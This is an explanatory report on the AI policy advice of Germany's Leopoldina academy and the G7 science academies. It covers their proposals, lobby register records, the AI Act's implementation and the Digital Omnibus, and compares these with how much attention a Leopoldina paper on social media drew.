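Weather services around the world now run AI models alongside conventional physical ones. The AI models are much faster and do better on several important measures. Forecasters can check a forecast for tomorrow against tomorrow's weather, but they cannot yet test how well the models will work in a future climate. The Academy considers this an open question because the models learned from past weather.

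Making AI easier to use does not always require a change in the law. Fabian Isensee, who received a Leopoldina prize in 2025, developed nnU-Net, a program that marks organs or tumours in medical images. It adapts to different tasks, so hospital researchers can use it without knowing much about AI. Isensee released it as open-source software.

On the same page, the Academy insists that people check AI results in medicine. It is more hopeful about explainable AI than Simon and colleagues, who doubted that explanations of complex models can be trusted. It also calls the step from assistants to agents a turning point and says that autonomous agents must stay under human control. Simon and colleagues had dismissed the debate about AI ending humanity as a distraction. The Academy clearly regards losing control of an agent as a real problem, though it need not end in catastrophe.

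The annual assembly on 25 and 26 September 2025 covered many of the same uses, from cancer diagnosis to weather forecasting. According to the Leopoldina, a panel also discussed which intellectual work people should not hand over to AI. Nadja Klein, an AI researcher from Karlsruhe, argued for using AI to adapt education to individual learners.

The Academy's president was more concerned about Germany's position in AI research. In *Begrüßung und Ansprache der Präsidentin*, Rockenbach (2025) warned that the United States and China could pull further ahead, partly because German universities and companies cooperate less on AI than in other fields. Leading researchers also move to rich technology companies ever earlier in their careers. Rockenbach recommended investing in regional networks of universities, research institutes and companies, much as the medical group did nine months later. The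 Presidium has also adopted, and regularly reviews, guidelines for using language models in the Academy's publications.

### The G7 academies and a "CERN for AI"

Universities also lack the computing power of these companies, and the Leopoldina has looked for an international solution with the other G7 science academies. Their *Advanced Technologies and Data Security* (2025) proposes a "CERN for AI". CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where many countries share particle accelerators that would be too expensive for most of them alone. According to the Leopoldina, a similar institution for AI would give researchers access to computing power, help them create data sets and let researchers from richer and poorer countries learn from each other.

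The comparison with CERN has limits. An accelerator can last for decades, whereas AI chips become outdated within years, so the members would have to keep buying new ones. Publishing a powerful AI model is also riskier than publishing the discovery of a particle, because the model can be sold or misused, so an AI laboratory would need rules on who may use its computers and which results it should release. The Academy's short accounts of the proposal mention neither such rules nor a budget.

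The academies also called for "data justice", which according to the Leopoldina means using personal data fairly and protecting children, older people and people with cognitive impairments from its misuse. The academies recommended open-source software for more security and transparency, and regulation of generative AI to curb disinformation. Such regulation could range from labels to duties for platforms to limits on content, which would affect free speech very differently.

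The G7 academies' concerns have changed considerably since 2019, when the Leopoldina and its partners issued a statement on AI and society. They signed a second statement with the same title in April 2024. The Leopoldina's *Brain Health, the Arctic and Satellites* (2026) presents the three subjects the academies chose that year, with AI appearing mainly as a tool for brain research.

| Year | Main concerns about AI | What the academies asked for |
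|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Bias, jobs, unexplained decisions, autonomous weapons | Research on explainable AI; a chance for people to challenge decisions |
| 2024 | Misuse, loss of human control, false content, copyright | Formal safety guarantees; independent testing; wider access to computing power |
| 2025 | Misuse of data, disinformation, social inequality | A "CERN for AI"; fair use of personal data; regulation of generative AI |
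| 2026 | Privacy and fairness in brain research | Data sharing across borders; ethical oversight |

The academies' safety demands became much stricter between 2019 and 2024. In 2019 they wrote that applications involving vulnerable people "may require provably correct systems". In 2024 they said that as AI becomes more capable and harder to control, formal safety guarantees will be necessary before anyone deploys it, and that developers should have to show that their systems stay within limits set by society. They did not explain what a formal guarantee would look like for a language model. Engineers can prove that a small program meets an exact specification, but it is difficult even to write a specification for an agent that reads doctors' notes and coordinates treatment.

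This position is hard to reconcile with the medical brief, which opposes additional complex approval procedures for agents. The two could be compatible if existing rules for medical devices already provided the necessary guarantees, but the brief does not show that they do. The Leopoldina signed the stricter text as an institution, so that text is the better guide to its position.

By contrast, the academies became more favorable to open-source AI. In 2024 they said that large open models benefited researchers but posed risks to the public, and they wanted democratic oversight of decisions to release powerful ones. In 2025 they recommended open-source solutions to improve security. These positions can both be right, since a small program for protecting data is less dangerous than a powerful general model.

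The G7 science academies' *Advancing Brain Health (including Mental Health) for Global Societal Resilience* (2026) returns to the conflict between using health data and protecting it. It recommends federated learning, among other methods. Each hospital trains a shared model on its own records and passes on only the changes to the model, so the records stay at the hospital. This could give researchers some of the benefits that the German medical group wants without collecting patient data centrally, although the shared changes can still reveal something about individuals. It would not solve the whole problem for an agent in an emergency department, which needs the patient's own record to be useful.

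## What German and EU policymakers did with the advice

The Leopoldina's recent AI papers reached politicians in Berlin, and a leading politician discussed generative AI in public with one of the scientists involved. The evidence that official documents cite the papers, or that political decisions followed their advice, is much weaker.

### What the Academy sent

Organisations that try to influence German federal law list the papers they send, and the recipients, in the Bundestag's lobby register (Lobbyregister). The brief on agentic AI was sent on 24 June 2026, according to its entry, *Handlungsansätze für die Schaffung rechtlicher und ethischer Voraussetzung für agentische KI* (2026). The Academy's general entry, *Deutsche Akademie der Naturforscher Leopoldina e.V* (2025), and its 2026 update under the same title cover other papers.

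| Paper | Sent | Recipients in the Bundestag | Recipients in the federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper on generative AI | 19 October 2024 | Its organs | Chancellery and seven ministries, including the Foreign Office |
| S7 statement on technology and data security | 6 May 2025 | None listed | Chancellery |
| Discussion paper on social media and young people | 13 August 2025 | Parliamentary groups, committees, members and organs | Chancellery and five ministries |
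| Brief on health data | 9 June 2026 | Members | Ministries for digital affairs, research, health and the economy |
| Brief on agentic AI | 24 June 2026 | Members | The same four ministries |

The G7 science academies' 2025 statement went to the Chancellery six days before publication, which makes sense because the academies write for the heads of government. But the entry does not list the research ministry as a recipient, although the statement also proposed a "CERN for AI" that the ministry would probably have to help pay for. In 2026 the Academy distributed the S7 statement on brain health more widely, to the research ministry and members of the Bundestag.

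The register has two large gaps. The Leopoldina first registered on 13 July 2022, nearly thirteen months after its joint statement on digitalisation and democracy, so the entries cannot show who received that statement. The entries also cover only the Bundestag and the federal government, so anything the Leopoldina sent to the European Commission or the European Parliament would not appear, even though it filed both the generative AI paper and the 2025 S7 statement under "EU legislation".

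The entries also show how closely each paper was tied to a pending decision. The Academy said the generative AI paper was meant to provide orientation, and it named no bill or existing law for that paper or for the agentic AI brief. The health data brief responds to a draft law on data and digital innovation in health care that the health ministry published on 6 May 2026. It criticises the draft for lacking clear incentives, binding standards and measurable goals, and calls for compulsory interoperability throughout the health system, so that hospitals and practices can exchange data even if they use different software. Anyone can later compare the final law with these demands, which is hardly possible with a paper meant to provide orientation.

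According to the Lobbyregister, the Leopoldina spent between €3.32 and €3.33 million on representing its interests to policymakers in 2025, and the work occupied the equivalent of about 22 full-time staff. In 2023 it spent about €2.9 million and used the equivalent of about 17 full-time staff. These figures cover all its subjects, from peatland to obesity. Three of the four staff members who edited the generative AI paper are among the 26 people registered as representing the Academy. They can therefore explain a text they know well to a ministry, but the register does not record whether anyone there read it.

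### A debate in 2025 and testimony in 2023

The clearest example of discussion is the online debate on trust in generative AI between Judith Simon, Niki Kilbertus and Ronja Kemmer on 1 October 2025. It lasted an hour, according to Die Junge Akademie's *Leopoldina Lunchtalk* (2025). The Academy's annual report describes Kemmer as a deputy chair of the CDU/CSU parliamentary group responsible for research and digitalisation.

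Simon had argued in a co-written paper, according to the Academy's summary, that trust depends on responsible design, political regulation and public negotiation. Kemmer's party governs under a coalition agreement of May 2025 that promises an innovation-friendly implementation of the AI Act, better digital infrastructure and more competitiveness. The Leopoldina writes that the event brought these different perspectives together, but it does not report that either speaker changed position or that Kemmer promised anything. There is some value in a politician with influence on digital policy hearing the criticism directly, but one conversation a year after publication is weak evidence of an effect.

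Simon advised the Bundestag before the Leopoldina paper existed. On 26 April 2023 the committee for education, research and technology assessment held an expert discussion about ChatGPT. Simon's written opinion for it is dated 21 April. On the same day, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023), the committee published a study of the chatbot that it had commissioned in February. It also invited written views from people closer to business, such as Tina Klüwer, whose *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT* (2023) lists her affiliations as a start-up centre and the German AI association.

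In their 2024 paper, Simon and colleagues cite this opinion for the four kinds of deception and give Simon's affiliation there as the University of Hamburg. The committee therefore had this argument eighteen months before the Academy published it. The paper's examples of AI in foreign courts also rest on 2021 work by the Bundestag's research service. In both cases, the Leopoldina paper used material from parliament. If a committee member now talks about the four kinds of deception, the idea may come from Simon's testimony, and it would be impossible to isolate the Academy's influence.

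### Citations would be better evidence

A bill or ministry paper that cites a Leopoldina text would at least show that an official had used it. The lobby register doesn't record such citations, only what organisations send. The section on generative AI in the Academy's annual report for 2025 mentions the debate with Kemmer but no such citation, although the report lists the political appearances of the social media paper one by one. The Academy has good reason to report its successes, so the omission suggests that it knew of no citations that year. This doesn't prove that there were none, since a civil servant can use a paper without telling the Academy. The report also covers only 2025, so it leaves out the agentic AI brief of June 2026 and any earlier citations of the 2021 statement.

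A citation can be weak evidence of influence, because officials sometimes cite a respected source for a decision they have already made. They can also use a paper's argument without citing it. Stronger evidence would be a proposal that changed after the advice arrived, along with some reason to think the advice caused the change.

### Policy has moved closer to the medical brief

German and EU AI policy since 2025 looks closer to the advice to make AI easier to use than to the advice to close gaps in the law. The coalition agreement is the clearest example. "Innovation-friendly" is a broad term, but it gives priority to companies and hospitals that find the rules too burdensome, much as the medical brief does. Simon and colleagues, by contrast, had asked for attention to risks that the rules missed.

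Germany's law to implement the AI Act is harder to classify. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the responsible authorities and to adopt rules on violations and on promoting innovation. Germany missed the deadline, which the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* attributes to the early end of the previous government in late 2024. The digital ministry's draft followed in September 2025. It would make the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, the central authority.

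On 1 April 2026, eight months after the deadline, the umbrella organisation of the German chambers of commerce, DIHK (2026), was still calling for the law to be passed quickly. It warned that Germany might not designate in time the bodies that check whether certain AI products, for example in biometrics, comply with the Act. Companies that need a certificate would then have to wait. It also complained of confusion over which authority would be responsible for what.

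A business organisation has reason to demand an implementing law, because without an authority, companies still have to comply with the Act but have nobody to ask about it. The delay also works against both lines of the Leopoldina's advice. The medical group wants authorities that advise hospitals as well as police them, and the protections that Simon and colleagues consider insufficient are even weaker if nobody enforces them. The collapse of a coalition caused the delay, so it is weak evidence of what the government thought of anyone's advice.

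With the Digital Omnibus, the EU chose to delay the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review, it has been in force since 27 July 2026 and postpones those duties until December 2027 at the earliest. They include the human oversight that Simon and colleagues doubted would work for long court records. The delay gives companies more time, which is in the spirit of the medical brief, but it doesn't provide the uniform data rules, specific law for health care and clarity about liability that the brief asked for. The high-risk duties will still apply when the delay ends.

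The dates make it very unlikely that the brief caused any of this. The coalition agreement was more than a year old when the brief appeared. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus by 20 November 2025, when the Science Media Center collected experts' reactions to it, but the Leopoldina's medical group did not discuss agentic AI until January 2026. When the brief reached Berlin, the Omnibus was 33 days from entering into force. The Academy's president had argued for a stronger German AI industry in September 2025, but that was also after the coalition agreement.

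A simpler explanation for the resemblance could also be that the government was responding to widespread criticism. Critics had long complained that the AI Act held back innovation, was unclearly worded and fit newer technology such as language models badly. A government that wanted growth could have heard this without reading a medical policy brief. Because many people were making the same demands, the resemblance does not show whose advice the government followed.

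The Omnibus also bans AI apps that undress people in pictures. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's "AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying" (December 2026). Simon and colleagues had warned about faked images, and their paper had gone to seven ministries two years earlier, but the loud public debate about AI-generated nude pictures since then explains the ban much better than the paper does.

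Some of the paper's concerns also have supporters in parliament. Printed paper 21/4758 of the Deutscher Bundestag calls for a stricter AI Act and opposes new exceptions for AI in data protection law. Developers would have to disclose the training data of every AI application on the market, and could train generative AI on copyrighted works only with permission and for appropriate payment. This is close to the complaint by Simon and colleagues that authors and artists receive no compensation, and it goes further than anything the Omnibus did. But artists have an obvious interest of their own in demanding payment, so this similarity is no better evidence of influence than the one between the Omnibus and the medical brief.

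### Why a paper on social media got more attention

A Leopoldina discussion paper can attract far more attention than any of those on AI. *Social Media and the Mental Health of Children and Adolescents* applies the precautionary principle: the state should act on signs of harm even before scientists know how large the risk is. Its main proposals were unusually concrete:

- Children under 13 should not have social media accounts.
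- Those aged 13 to 15 should need their parents' consent by law.
- Platforms should adapt their services for everyone aged 13 to 17, for instance by limiting addictive functions.
- Schools should ban the use of private smartphones up to and including year 10.
- Nurseries and schools should teach a fixed set of digital skills.

The paper suggests checking ages with the European digital identity wallet, an EU project that should let people prove their age without revealing other data.

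By the end of 2025 the media had mentioned the paper almost 2,500 times, according to the Leopoldina. Its authors spoke to the commission that supervises the protection of minors in the media on 10 September, and to the education ministers of Thuringia, Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt on 26 September. On 27 November the education committee of Saxony-Anhalt's state parliament held a public hearing on the paper. At a second lunch talk in December, watched by about 200 people, Indra Spiecker gen. Döhmann debated the paper with a Social Democratic member of the Bundestag, the head of the federal agency for the protection of minors in the media and a lobbyist for Meta.

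Most reactions at the hearing were positive. The experts particularly supported age-appropriate services for young people and the teaching of digital skills. They mainly criticised the uniform smartphone ban. This account comes from the Academy itself. The hearing also took place in the Academy's home state, which helps to fund it, so a hearing in Bavaria or in the Bundestag would be stronger evidence of the paper's reach. Still, elected politicians spent a session on the text and called experts to assess it, and the Academy reports nothing comparable for its papers on AI.

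The annual report covers the first four and a half months after the paper's publication. It mentions no law that adopted the age limits, but it ends before 2026, when legislators would have had time to act on them. The success it documents is therefore limited to attention and discussion. If politicians adopted an age limit later, that alone would not show that the paper influenced them, because others in the debate were making similar demands.

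Specific proposals may have had more influence than general ones. Journalists can put "no accounts under 13" in a headline, and a committee can vote on it. By contrast, Simon and colleagues advise "extreme caution" with AI in the courts, which hardly anyone would oppose and which is too vague to show whether a judge has followed it. They could have proposed, for example, that courts may not use an AI summary of a criminal trial record unless someone has read the whole record. That would have started an argument about costs and staff, and a justice minister would have had to take a side.

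But the two papers differed in other ways. Nearly every family with children has an opinion about smartphones, and the German states can set policy for their own schools. The AI Act is EU law and was already in force when the generative AI paper came out. Less than three weeks after the Academy sent that paper to the ministries, the coalition running them broke up. The social media paper went to a government that was three months old, and to far more people in the Bundestag.

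At the hearing, the experts liked the rather general idea of teaching digital skills, while the smartphone ban, which was among the most specific proposals with its exact limit of year 10, drew the most criticism. With only two papers to compare, any explanation is a guess, but precise proposals probably help a paper get noticed because people can disagree with them, and they don't necessarily make agreement more likely.

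### The plan to evaluate results

The Leopoldina's Presidium adopted *Strategy 2030* in November 2025, which aims to make its policy advice more effective over the next five years. The Academy plans to evaluate the results of its advice systematically and to monitor political developments on each subject. The annual report does not specify what would count as a result or whether the findings will be made public.

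So far the Academy has judged the social media paper by how widely and factually people discussed it. By that standard, a paper on AI that led three officials to rewrite one paragraph of a bill would look like a failure. But counting only changes in the law would miss papers from which members of parliament learned how a technology works.

The health data brief would be a good first test. The Academy could compare the May 2026 draft, point by point, with the law the Bundestag eventually passes, and ask health ministry officials why they made each change. It should also ask why the ministry rejected other demands, and check which other organisations had asked for the same changes. For the agentic AI brief, it would first have to decide which law it wants to change.
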